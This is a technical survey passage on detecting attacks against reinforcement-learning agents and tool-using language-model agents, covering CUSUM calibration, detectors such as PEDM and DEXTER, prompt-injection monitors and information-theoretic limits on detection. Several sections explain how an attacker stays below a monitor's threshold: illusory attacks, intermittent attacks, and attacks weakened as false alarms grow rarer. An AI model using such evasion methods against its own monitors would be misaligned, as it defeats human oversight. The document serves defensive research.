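Every score discards part of the observation. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the attacked and clean distributions of the scores is at most the divergence between the corresponding distributions of the observations. If an attack leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged, accumulating more scores doesn't help detect it, even if the full observations would reveal it.

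To accumulate scores, the victim subtracts an allowance $k$ from each score $A_t$ and applies the CUSUM rule to $A_t-k$. The allowance must be above the average clean score and below the average attacked score. A threshold of $\ln\gamma$ no longer guarantees a mean time to false alarm of $\gamma$, because $e^{A_t-k}$ may average more than one in clean runs. The victim therefore has to set the threshold from data.

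### Calibrating the alarm on clean runs

The usual way to set the threshold is to hold out some clean runs from training, record the statistic's highest value in each, and put the threshold near the top of these values. Suppose the victim has $n$ such runs and sets the threshold at the highest value of all. If the next clean run is of the same kind as the others, each of the $n+1$ runs is equally likely to have the highest value, so the chance of a false alarm in the next run is at most $1/(n+1)$. A false-alarm rate of at most 1% per run therefore requires 99 calibration runs.

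This rate is an average over all the calibration sets the victim might have collected. A threshold from one particular set of 99 runs has about a 37% chance of giving a true false-alarm rate above 1%. To be 95% sure of a rate below 1%, the victim needs 299 runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calibrates monitors of language models with both kinds of guarantee and recommends the stricter kind when even a single safety violation would be serious and there is enough data.

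Calibration works even if the clean model is poor, because the model's errors raise the statistic in the calibration runs too. The threshold is then higher, so the victim detects fewer attacks. Calibration also doesn't assume that successive scores are independent, since it treats each run as a single unit.

The guarantee depends on the next run being like the calibration runs, including in length and environment. If the statistic drifts upward in clean runs, a threshold calibrated on runs of 1,000 steps will fail in runs of 10,000. If new lighting or a worn joint raises the average clean score to $\delta$ above the allowance, the statistic reaches a threshold $h$ within about $h/\delta$ steps on average.

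Changes to the agent's policy also increase a learned model's prediction errors. The policy cancels from an exact likelihood ratio, but a learned model is accurate only for the states and actions in its training data, and a new policy takes the agent to other states.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measured how well a monitor works when the agent's underlying language model changes. The monitor predicts each step of an agent's run from the earlier steps, using the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and the tool calls, and accumulates the prediction errors with CUSUM. Dubey calibrated it on healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B, then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks, tools and injected faults. On Llama, it raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.527. AUROC is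 the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After recalibration on Llama, the AUROC was 0.885.

Recalibrating after every change restores the false-alarm rate only if the new runs are free of attacks. If an attacker is already present, the victim will calibrate the alarm to treat the attack as normal.

### Scores that rise during a clean run

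Prediction errors can depend on the stage of the run even when the environment hasn't changed. A simulated lander, for example, is harder to predict when it touches the ground than when it is falling. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) name this effect as one of the two faults that most often inflate the results reported for such detectors. Researchers often test a detector by starting an anomaly partway through a run and checking whether the scores are higher afterwards. When Mittag and colleagues applied this test to runs with no anomaly, using an imaginary starting point, eight of fifteen detectors appeared to find one.

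Their remedy is to compare each score with the score at the same step of a clean run with the same random seed. In an earlier benchmark on the lander, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under this comparison.

The same problem affects a deployed alarm. A CUSUM statistic with a constant allowance may fall early in a clean run and climb towards the end. Mittag and colleagues correct for this by recording the mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of the clean scores $i_t$ at every step $t$, and using

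$$z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

as the score. Because of the absolute value, unusually low scores count as well as high ones. The correction suits runs that always start in the same way. A robot that works continuously has no step number to calibrate against, though it could use something similar, such as the phase of its work cycle.

### Learned dynamics and time-series features

The first research on such detectors for reinforcement learning looked at faults rather than attacks. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built test environments whose dynamics change during a run, and a recurrent network that predicts future states from past ones. The network's prediction error is the anomaly score. In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM, which trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. PEDM did better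 than the recurrent network in almost every case on environments with altered gravity or body speeds. It is also the detector that researchers have used to test illusory attacks.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that one-step prediction misses disturbances that are small at each step but persist over time, such as a smudge on a camera lens that causes the same kind of error in every frame. Their detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each state variable and computes many standard features of the series, such as its peaks, its correlation with its own past and its frequency spectrum. An isolation forest then scores the features by splitting the data at random until each point stands alone, which tends to take fewer splits for unusual points. DEXTER averages the scores over all state variables,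 and a variant, DEXTER+C, accumulates them with CUSUM.

In their main test, the observations are noisy from the start. At a random step, the noise becomes correlated over time, either from each step to the next or only across every second step, while its magnitude stays the same. The table compares the results with those of PEDM, which Nasvytis and colleagues also combined with CUSUM. The table also includes their tests on an older set of faults, such as altered actions or body masses. An episode lasts about 200 steps, and a detector that never raises an alarm scores the full length.

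| Environment and change | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, DEXTER | Steps to alarm, PEDM with CUSUM | Steps to alarm, DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, sensor noise becomes correlated | 0.51–0.62 | 0.81–0.93 | 79–199 | 13–23 |
| Acrobot, sensor noise becomes correlated | 0.50–0.57 | 0.71–0.99 | 80–199 | 8–43 |
| Reacher, noise correlated from step to step | 0.81–0.87 | 0.67–0.97 | 18–21 | 12–61 |
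| Reacher, noise correlated across two steps | 0.50–0.51 | 0.60–0.63 | 194–201 | 72–197 |
| CartPole, minor faults | 0.59–0.82 | 0.72–0.76 | 76–200 | 42–48 |
| CartPole, severe faults | 0.90–1.00 | 0.55–0.71 | 1–3 | 50–200 |
| Reacher, severe faults | 0.56–0.99 | 0.62–0.73 | 53–201 | 52–130 |

DEXTER is better at detecting slow, patterned disturbances and PEDM at detecting sudden large ones, so Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running both. The last row also shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still be slow to raise an alarm. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, PEDM had an AUROC of at least 0.95 for four of the five severe faults, yet for three of them its CUSUM version took more than 190 steps on average. This may be because a few large prediction errors in clean runs pushed the threshold very high.

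Nasvytis and colleagues compared scores before and after the change within one episode, a practice that Mittag and colleagues later criticised, so drift in clean scores may account for part of their AUROC figures. DEXTER+C's alarm rule also subtracts exactly the average clean score, leaving no allowance. In clean runs the statistic therefore behaves like a random walk without drift, and its typical maximum grows with the square root of the run's length. A threshold that gives false alarms in 1% of runs of one length would give them in about 32% of runs four times as long.

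Another problem is that the published pseudocode resets the running sum at zero during monitoring but not during calibration. The monitored statistic is therefore never lower than the calibrated one and is often higher. Under the same random-walk approximation, this roughly doubles the false-alarm rate from the intended 1%. Adding a small positive allowance and using the same reset during calibration would fix both problems.

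Mittag and colleagues have since compared fifteen detectors, including PEDM and both versions of DEXTER, in six environments with ten separately trained policies each. Their own detector compares how well one network predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous one. It had the highest AUROC, 0.958, and scored a transition in 1.7 microseconds, compared with 222 for PEDM. However, they recommend a version that only predicts the next state, because it did about as well on AUROC and raised the alarm sooner.

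Most of the improvement came from averaging the scores over the last 20 steps, which added 0.040 to the AUROC. The theory of sequential tests predicts a gain from averaging. Correcting for the time step added 0.009, and including the agent's actions in the model added 0.010. However, a threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous steps also flagged 12.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, a clean run of 1,000 steps would produce about 128 flags, too many for an operator to stop the agent at each one.

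### Detectors built for attacks

*Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2024) describes a detector that clusters transitions instead of modelling the dynamics. It treats each transition (state, action, next state and reward) as a point and groups about 25,000 clean transitions into up to 1,024 clusters. The detector stops the agent if a new transition lies further from the nearest cluster centre than that cluster's radius.

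A small maze shows why these detectors use whole transitions instead of states. The attacker makes the agent believe it has arrived in one square when it is in another. Both squares are familiar, so a detector that looks only at states finds nothing. A detector that looks at transitions can detect the attack because the agent could not have moved to the reported square in one step.

With 1,024 clusters, the detector caught 84–100% of attacks on a grid world, 69–86% on CartPole, 83–100% on Acrobot and 61–80% on Mountain Car. These figures don't count false alarms. Each cluster's radius is the average distance of its clean transitions from the centre, so in environments with continuous states a large share of clean transitions, often around half, lies outside it. The rule would therefore stop a clean run almost at once. When Majadas and colleagues varied the threshold instead, the area under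 the curve was above 0.8 on the grid world and CartPole, but lower on the other two tasks. The detector also tests each transition separately, so it can't add up weak evidence.

An older detector monitors the victim's actions. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) measures how often each action follows each other action in clean episodes and compares this with the current episode. In the Atari game Freeway, the detector achieved perfect precision and recall in 12 of 15 setups. Monitoring actions is practical because an Atari agent has only a few to count, whereas the probability of a screen image is very hard to estimate. In principle, the actions add nothing to a complete record of observations, since the policy cancels from the likelihood ratio. The detector assumes that the attack continues throughout the episode, so a less frequent attack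 could escape it, according to the paper.

In a team of agents, each member can also watch the others for signs that an attacker has compromised them. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kazari, Shereen and Dán trained a recurrent network to predict the probabilities of a teammate's actions from what the observing agent can see. They used these predictions to score how normal the teammate's actual actions were.

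In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) extended the approach to continuous actions such as steering angles. The network now predicts a Gaussian distribution for the teammate's next action, and a two-sided CUSUM accumulates deviations of the normality score in either direction. They tested the detector on PettingZoo, a standard collection of multi-agent environments.

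The second side is necessary because a compromised teammate can also be too predictable. If a two-dimensional action follows the predicted Gaussian, its squared distance from the predicted mean, measured in standard deviations, averages 2. A compromised teammate that acts erratically raises this average. One that always takes the predicted mean action has a distance of 0, so a test only for unlikely actions would not flag it.

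The usual guarantees hold again when the clean distribution is public. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks against Correlated Equilibria*, by Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, studies a mediator, such as a route-planning service, that draws its recommendations to a group of players from a known distribution. The attacker replaces this distribution, and the victim monitors its own payoffs. For a given KL divergence from the clean distribution, the most harmful replacement multiplies the clean probability of each payoff $u$ by $e^{-\theta u}$ and rescales, which makes low payoffs more likely. A generalized CUSUM that considers every $\theta$ above some minimum achieves the shortest possible detection delay against such attacks when false alarms are very rare. An attacker who knows the detection rule may still do more damage with a distribution outside this family.

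### Realistic false images

Sun and colleagues set learned detectors a harder test with realistic false images, generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture. They tested two detectors on Freeway against these images and several older attacks. Both detectors measure how far the pixels move from one frame to the next. One raises the alarm when this distance is far from its clean median for three frames in a row, and the other accumulates the deviations with CUSUM.

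The two detectors had the same result on every attack. They caught all the attacks that add strong pixel noise and some of those that add weak noise, but missed small rotations and shifts of the whole image and both kinds of diffusion attack. Accumulation made no difference, because an image with a pedestrian removed can have almost the same amount of movement as a genuine one.

Sun and colleagues also tried a detector that recognises images made by diffusion models. It identified nearly all ordinary diffusion images but almost none of those made by the attack. They suspect that steering the images towards harmful content moves them away from what the model would normally produce, so they lack the model's usual traces.

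These results show that two simple scores and one image classifier fail on one or two games, not that the observations contain no evidence. Sun and colleagues note that one version of their attack keeps most of the true scene and removes only the objects that matter, which can leave small inconsistencies between frames. An agent that knows enough about the environment might notice them, for example when a pedestrian disappears halfway across a road. The other version fabricates a consistent sequence of observations from start to finish, but a single trusted look at the true state would expose it.

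### Agents that read tool outputs

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the emails, web pages or files that a language-model assistant reads through tools. The model reads instructions and data as a single stream of text, so it may follow the planted instructions as if they came from its user. Tool outputs vary too much for anyone to specify their probability distribution when there is no attack, so most defences use a classifier that scores each event, such as a message or a tool result, for signs of an attack.

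In *Amplify, Don't Create*, Corll (2026) tested whether accumulating such scores helps. The monitor adds up each event's score minus the median score of harmless events, resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative, and takes the highest value the sum reaches in the run. On 9 attacks and 40 clean runs, this gave an area under the curve of 0.858, compared with 0.766 for single events, a difference of 0.092 (95% interval 0.025 to 0.155).

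Most of this improvement doesn't require accumulation. Taking the highest single score in each run gave 0.828, and the remaining difference of 0.031 is compatible with zero. The comparison also mixes two tasks, because the lower figure comes from ranking 33 attack events against 83 harmless ones, while the others come from ranking whole runs. An attack run usually contains some bland events, which reduce the lower figure but hardly affect the others.

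Accumulation should help most when an attack is spread over several events, each too weakly suspicious to trigger an alarm alone. Corll built such attacks and compared them with runs containing the same number of harmless insertions. In 17 of 24 pairings on code-repository tasks, the insertions raised the accumulated score more in the attack run than in the harmless one, which gives an area under the curve of 0.708. The area for the highest single score was 0.417, so the accumulated score reflected a difference that no single event showed.

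Accumulation failed on a broader set of tasks, with an area of 0.167. The classifier gave nearly every action a score of about 0.42, whether or not it served the attacker, and no choice of allowance separated the two groups. By the data-processing inequality, the sum can't contain evidence that the individual scores lack.

The study is very small, and its positive result for spread-out attacks comes from comparing four attack runs, drawn from three tasks, with six harmless runs. Corll gives no confidence interval for this result because it would cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. He presents the work as a study of a mechanism, not as a usable detector. Running more language models on the same three tasks would add runs but little independent evidence, because runs of the same task share its structure. Many evaluations of agents count such runs as independent.

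Larger datasets are now available. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) contains 12,536 synthetic runs generated with a single open language model. Labels on every step distinguish normal steps, the step where the injection enters, steps that serve the attacker, and injections that the agent resists. A simple classifier using surface features of a run detected 55.4% of the attacks. It detected 88% of those in which the attacker keeps control until the end, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent returns to its task after one or two bad steps and 23.1% of those in which the agent acts on the injection only later. It also flagged resisted attacks almost twice as often as normal runs.

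If a monitor flags an attack that the agent resisted, the flag is correct when the monitor is testing whether someone has manipulated the observations, but a false alarm when it is testing whether the agent is misbehaving.

These runs average fewer than six steps, which leaves little time to accumulate evidence. If three steps remain after the injection, a threshold of 100 requires about 1.5 nats per step, ten times what the door sensor provides under the 30% attack. Dubey's results show the same limit. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than a memoryless detector's when at least nine steps followed the fault, but only 9 points higher when at most three did. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the fault, and the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

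The faults Dubey studied were mostly accidents such as loops and failing tools, but some runs contained corrupted tool results, which are closer to an attack on observations. Depending on the collection of runs, the original monitor detected 0% to 20% of the cases in which a tool returned the wrong document and 5% to 50% of those with malformed data. Adding measurements that compare each tool result with the query and with other results raised the overall detection rate for corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

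Fixed rules sometimes did better than statistics. One rule checked that each tool result had a form the tool could return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the corrupted results. As with the locked door, one violation is enough for an alarm. Such a rule cannot detect false content in the correct form.

### Monitors that test for failure

With enough labelled runs, a monitor can estimate a likelihood ratio for scores even when it can't do so for text, because scores are single numbers and their densities are much easier to learn than those of whole documents. E-valuator (Sadhuka et al., 2025) does this when another model, the verifier, scores an agent's steps. It estimates the density of the scores at each step and builds an e-process from the density ratio, with successful runs as the null hypothesis.

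An estimated ratio is an exact e-process only if the density estimates are correct. Schirmer and colleagues compared two versions of E-valuator with a much simpler monitor, which raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed, calibrated threshold. They tested the monitors on two language models' solutions to mathematics problems and on two sets of conversations containing harmful requests. On the weaker model's solutions, the version of E-valuator with an anytime guarantee exceeded its permitted false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, probably because of errors in the density estimates. The other monitors stayed within their limits.

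The simple threshold was competitive with E-valuator in the share of bad runs it caught. E-valuator caught more on one set of conversations, and the threshold caught more on the other. The threshold also raised alarms earlier, after about half of the solution on the mathematics problems. But each monitor's average delay includes only the runs it caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late in the run will appear slower.

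The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's scores with the language model's own confidence in its words, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% false-alarm rate fell from over 90% to around 50%.

Both monitors test the null hypothesis that the run will end in a correct or harmless result against the alternative that it won't, so neither tests for an attack. An agent that ignores a planted instruction satisfies the null, and so does one that completes its task well using a manipulated but harmless document. An agent can also fail without any interference, as the weaker model did on 74% of the mathematics problems. An alarm therefore gives the operator a reason to stop the run but doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with it.

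The calibration also assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The false-alarm guarantee needs this only for good runs, so it can hold even when some of the other runs are under attack. The detection rates have no such guarantee, because they are measured on the failures in the calibration data, and an attacker can cause failures that the verifier scores as successes.

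## How long an attacker can avoid detection

An attacker who expects the victim to run a sequential test can try to leave as little evidence as possible. The time until detection then depends on the KL divergence between the attacked and clean models, which limits how accurate any test can be.

### A limit on every test

Suppose the victim uses any rule it likes to decide when to stop and whether to raise the alarm. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of an alarm in a clean run and $\beta$ the probability that an attacked run ends without one. The clean probability of a record is at least $e^{-\Lambda_\tau}$ times its probability under attack, where $\Lambda_\tau$ is the log-likelihood ratio when the victim stops. Adding up the records that end in an alarm gives

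$$\mathbb E_1\big[e^{-\Lambda_\tau}\mid\text{alarm}\big]\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the average of $\Lambda_\tau$ over these runs is at least $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$. The same steps show that it is at least $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$ over the attacked runs that end without an alarm. Weighting the two averages by how often each outcome happens under attack gives

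$$\mathbb E_1[\Lambda_\tau]\;\ge\;(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}+\beta\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

The left side is the expected amount of evidence the victim has collected when it stops. For independent readings, this equals the expected number of steps times the divergence per step, by Wald's identity. With 1% false alarms and 1% misses, the right side is 4.5 nats. If an attacker raises the door sensor's flip rate from 10% to 12%, the divergence is about 0.0021 nats per step, and the victim needs at least about 2,140 steps on average.

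*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) applies this inequality to tests that eventually detect every attack. For these tests $\beta=0$, so the expected number of steps is at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the divergence. A victim that chooses its actions in response to what it sees faces a similar limit. *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability* bounds the error probability for a tester who picks each input after seeing the earlier outputs and decides when to stop. The victim can choose actions that raise the evidence per step, but only up to the largest divergence any action offers.

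If the divergence is zero, the observations have the same distribution with or without an attack, so the test's verdict does too. The test can't both declare the run clean and raise the alarm, so the probabilities of these two outcomes sum to at most one. The first is the chance of being right in a clean run, and the second is the chance of being right under attack. The two error rates therefore sum to at least one under any stopping rule, if a test that never decides counts as an error. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both rates are then one half. This is true of a victim that tosses a fair coin, but one that always declares the run clean has error rates of 0 and 1.

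For small divergences, Pinsker's inequality gives a simple limit on how reliably the victim can detect an attack. If the expected evidence under attack is $D$ nats, the test's two error rates satisfy $\alpha+\beta\ge1-\sqrt{D/2}$. With 0.02 nats, they sum to at least 0.9.

### Illusory attacks

People who hide messages inside innocent-looking ones, a practice called steganography, also want to defeat every test at once. Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the search for a hidden message as a hypothesis test in 1998 and measured security by the KL divergence between innocent and altered messages. Franzmeyer and colleagues apply this idea to an agent's observations. Let $P_0$ be the law of the victim's record over a whole episode without an attack, and $P_\nu$ its law when the attacker follows the rule $\nu$. An ε-illusory attack is the most harmful attack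 that satisfies

$$D(P_0\,\|\,P_\nu)\le\varepsilon.$$

A perfect illusory attack has a divergence of exactly zero but doesn't have to be the most harmful attack of its kind.

In the paper's smallest example, each episode lasts one step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and chooses one of two actions. Without an attack, the victim's expected return is 1.

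An unrestricted attacker always shows the wrong state, which reduces the victim's return from 1 to 0. But the victim now observes A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, and after enough episodes it can notice. To stay undetectable, the attacker still shows B whenever the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B. Observation A then appears with probability $\frac23\times\frac12=\frac13$, as in clean episodes. In the remaining third of episodes, the attacker truthfully shows B and the victim chooses correctly, so its expected return is 1/6. (The returns fit a reward of 2 for the right action in A and 1/2 for the right action in B.) Staying undetectable therefore reduces the damage the attacker can do from 1 to 5/6.

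With a small divergence allowance $\varepsilon$, the attacker can recover a good part of that loss. If the attacker shows A in 60% of the episodes that start in B, observation A appears 40% of the time, and the return falls from 0.167 to 0.133 at a divergence of 0.0095 nats. For small $\varepsilon$, the return is about $\frac16-\frac13\sqrt\varepsilon$, so it falls fastest over the first few thousandths of a nat.

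The same calculation gives a divergence of $\frac13\ln2\approx0.231$ nats for the unrestricted attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues report about 0.11 from their experiment, and the stated probabilities do not explain the difference.

### Four simulated tasks and ten people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks between 2022 and 2024 on four standard control tasks. The victim's detector was PEDM with a CUSUM rule. The table gives the share of episodes with an alarm, followed by the victim's average return. The size budget was 0.2 for the conventional and ε-illusory attacks and 1 for the perfect attacks.

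| Task | No attack | Conventional learned attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%, −189 | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%, 500 | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%, 2,595 | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%, 958 | 96%, −761 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 |

The amount of damage an attacker gave up to stay hidden varied a lot between tasks. On CartPole, the ε-illusory attack did almost as much damage as the conventional one. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the perfect attack reduced the return by only 29%.

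The perfect illusory attacks would escape any detector that sees only the observations. However, the attacker knew the environment's dynamics and relied on symmetries in the starting positions of these four tasks, and other environments may have less symmetry to exploit. For the ε-illusory attacks, the allowance was adjusted to PEDM's sensitivity on each task, so their low alarm rates show only that they escaped one detector of that period. A newer detector might catch them.

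Ten graduate students who did not know the study's purpose watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole. They first saw a video of the unattacked system, then judged whether each later video showed the same system. They marked 34% of the unattacked videos as different, 32% of those with an ε-illusory attack, and more than 80% of those with a conventional attack.

The study by Franzmeyer and colleagues is too small to establish their conclusion that participants could not tell illusory attacks from clean runs. The published percentages fit 108 answers for each of the first two categories (which suggests nine participants rather than ten), so a true difference of about 12 percentage points in either direction is still plausible. The participants also rejected a third of the clean videos, so they were weak detectors.

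### Pooling many episodes

The constraint on an ε-illusory attack covers one episode. Exchanging the two laws in the error bound shows what it guarantees:

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no test on a single episode can detect the attack more than about 3.1% of the time. But a victim that keeps its records can test many episodes together. If the episodes are independent, their divergences add up to at most $n\varepsilon$ over $n$ episodes. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, a test on a fixed number of episodes would need at least about 450 to reach 1% false alarms and 1% misses.

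A fixed attack with a positive divergence therefore delays detection but can't prevent it if the attack continues in every episode. Santi and colleagues prove a similar result for a dishonest actuator in a finite environment that keeps returning to the same states. If the controller can watch forever, it is certain to detect the actuator unless the actuator reproduces the clean transition probabilities exactly.

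The published alarm rates show the effect of pooling. The ε-illusory tests covered four tasks at two budgets each. In four of these eight tests, the alarm never went off, although it went off in about 3% of clean episodes. On HalfCheetah the clean rate was 3.1%, so the probability of 147 clean episodes in a row without an alarm is below 1%. Each test covered 1,000 episodes, so if the reported zeros are exact, a victim that counted its alarms would have noticed that there were too few.

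The order of the two laws in the constraint also matters. The expected delay of a sequential test depends on $D(P_\nu\,\|\,P_0)$, the divergence averaged over attacked records, whereas the ε-illusory constraint limits $D(P_0\,\|\,P_\nu)$. For gentle attacks the two are nearly equal. In the one-step example with 40% A's they are 0.0097 and 0.0095 nats, and the victim needs about 470 episodes to reach a likelihood ratio of 100. For other attacks they can differ without limit:

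- An attacker who shows an impossible reading in 1% of episodes and otherwise imitates the clean law satisfies the constraint with $\varepsilon\approx0.01$. The victim detects this attack with certainty at the first impossible reading, after 100 episodes on average.
- An attacker who hides every obstacle violates the constraint for every finite $\varepsilon$, because the clean law gives obstacles a positive probability and the attacked law gives them none. Yet if a clean sensor reports an obstacle only once in a thousand readings, the victim gains just 0.001 nats per reading and needs about 4,600 readings to reach a ratio of 100.

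The definition excludes the second attack, even though that attack is dangerous and slow to detect. A defender who wants to know the worst a hidden attacker could do should limit $D(P_\nu\,\|\,P_0)$ instead.

Pooling is much less effective if the attacker is patient. Suppose the attacker in the one-step example acts in one randomly chosen episode out of ten. Observation A then appears 34% of the time overall, and the divergence falls by a factor of 100, to 0.0001 nats per episode. Detection takes about 46,000 episodes instead of 470. The attacker does a tenth of the damage per episode for a hundred times as long, so the total damage before detection is ten times as large.

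### Stealth measured per step

A per-episode limit is of little use for an agent that runs without interruption. Russo and Proutiere (2021), who study attacks that alter the victim's actions, call an attack $\varepsilon$-stealthy if its information rate $I$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

In their stockroom simulation, the stealthy attack took about three times as long to detect as a similarly harmful attack limited only in size, so its information rate was probably about a third as high. Neither attack was especially well hidden, since even the stealthier one was allowed 0.21 nats per step, more than the 0.154 of the attacker who flips the door reading 30% of the time.

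In linear systems with Gaussian noise, Russo and Proutiere prove that the best attack with Gaussian randomness balances damage and stealth better than any attack that is a fixed function of the state. They also find that in these systems, an attack that makes the controlled system unstable cannot remain stealthy.

A defender can use the same theory to assess a policy before deployment. Russo and Proutiere give a linear program that finds the least detectable attack capable of pushing the victim's average reward below a chosen level. An operator could run it for several policies and prefer the one under which harmful attacks are easiest to detect. But the program minimises an upper bound on $I$ that adds up the divergence of each substituted action separately. An attacker who mixes actions at random can make their combined effect look much more like the clean environment, just as choosing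 at random between two coins with opposite biases can imitate a fair coin. The true minimum may therefore be lower than the program's answer, in which case the program overstates how easy the attacks are to detect.

These results do not carry over directly to false observations. An attacker who alters actions can affect the next state only through the real environment, and that state is still observed accurately. If the attacker controls the observations instead, it can fabricate them, and in the cases above it could reduce the divergence to zero while still doing harm.

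### Attacks that weaken as false alarms become rarer

The delay no longer grows as $\ln\gamma/I$ if the attacker weakens the attack as the required mean time to false alarm $\gamma$ increases. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study this for a signal that the victim observes continuously, where exact formulas exist. If $D$ is the divergence per unit of time and $h$ the CUSUM threshold,

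$$\text{mean time to false alarm}=\frac{e^h-h-1}{D},\qquad \text{worst-case delay}=\frac{e^{-h}+h-1}{D}.$$

When the threshold is high, $e^h$ dominates the first formula and $h$ dominates the second, which gives the usual logarithmic law. When the threshold is near zero, both expressions are close to $h^2/(2D)$, so an alarm takes about as long with an attack as without one.

The victim sets $h$ so that the first formula equals $\gamma$. The outcome then depends on $\gamma D$, the evidence that the attack would produce in $\gamma$ steps:

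$$\text{delay}\approx\begin{cases}\dfrac{\ln(\gamma D)}{D} & \text{if }\gamma D\text{ grows without limit},\\[2mm] c\,\gamma,\ \ 0<c<1 & \text{if }\gamma D\text{ settles at a positive constant},\\[1mm] \gamma & \text{if }\gamma D\text{ tends to zero}.\end{cases}$$

Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert when the delay grows in proportion to $\gamma$. The test is then hardly worth running, because a victim that ignored its observations and raised the alarm every $\gamma$ steps would have the same mean time to false alarm and a delay of at most $\gamma$. The old law has to fail when $D=1/\gamma$ because it predicts a delay of $\gamma\ln\gamma$, which is longer than the delay of this simple timer.

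Readings that arrive one at a time are harder to analyse, because the statistic usually jumps past the threshold. Ramtin and colleagues (2026) prove that the same formulas hold in the limit if the average excess over the threshold shrinks to zero as the attack weakens. This condition holds for Gaussian readings and for sensors with finitely many possible readings, such as the door sensor. The exact result keeps the two directions of the divergence separate, but they become nearly equal for weak attacks.

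Suppose the door attacker raises the flip rate from 10% to 12%, and the victim wants a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 steps. The old law gives a detection delay of $9.21/0.0021\approx4{,}400$ steps. But a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is far too strict for such small increments, because it would produce a false alarm only about once in 5 million steps. The threshold that gives exactly 10,000 steps is about 3.2, and it reduces the delay to roughly 1,060 steps. Calibrating the threshold therefore saves far more time against a weak attack than against a strong one.

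The table shows what happens as the attacker reduces the flip rate further, assuming the victim knows each rate and calibrates its threshold exactly. The last column gives the number of flips the attack adds before the alarm.

| Flip rate under attack | Divergence per step (nats) | Expected delay (steps) | Extra flips before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.154 | 40 | 8 |
| 15% | 0.012 | 310 | 15 |
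| 12% | 0.0021 | 1,060 | 21 |
| 11% | 0.00054 | 2,300 | 23 |
| 10.5% | 0.00014 | 4,100 | 21 |
| 10.1% | 0.0000055 | 8,100 | 8 |

At a flip rate of 10.1%, the attacker goes undetected for most of the 10,000 steps but achieves very little. The total it achieves peaks at a flip rate of about 11%.

### The most damage before an alarm

The same pattern holds for Gaussian readings with variance 1. If the attacker shifts their mean by $m$ and increases their variance by $v$, the divergence is approximately

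$$D\approx\frac{m^2}{2}+\frac{v^2}{4}$$

when both changes are small. Ramtin and colleagues conclude that the attacker is covert if $m$ and $v$ both shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt\gamma$. With a shift of exactly $1/\sqrt\gamma$ and no change in variance, the delay is about $0.56\,\gamma$.

Damage here means the total shift, which is the shift per step multiplied by the expected delay before detection. The attacker does the most damage with a shift on the order of $1/\sqrt\gamma$, and the total damage then grows as $\sqrt\gamma$. For $\gamma=10{,}000$, by the formulas, the maximum is about 77 standard deviations, from a shift of 0.033 per step over about 2,300 steps. An attacker who shifts every reading by a full standard deviation lasts about 15 steps, for a total of 15 standard deviations.

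If an operator raises $\gamma$ from 10,000 to a million to make false alarms rarer, the fixed 30% attack on the door sensor runs for about 30 more steps before detection. But an attacker who adapts to $\gamma$ can do ten times as much damage as before.

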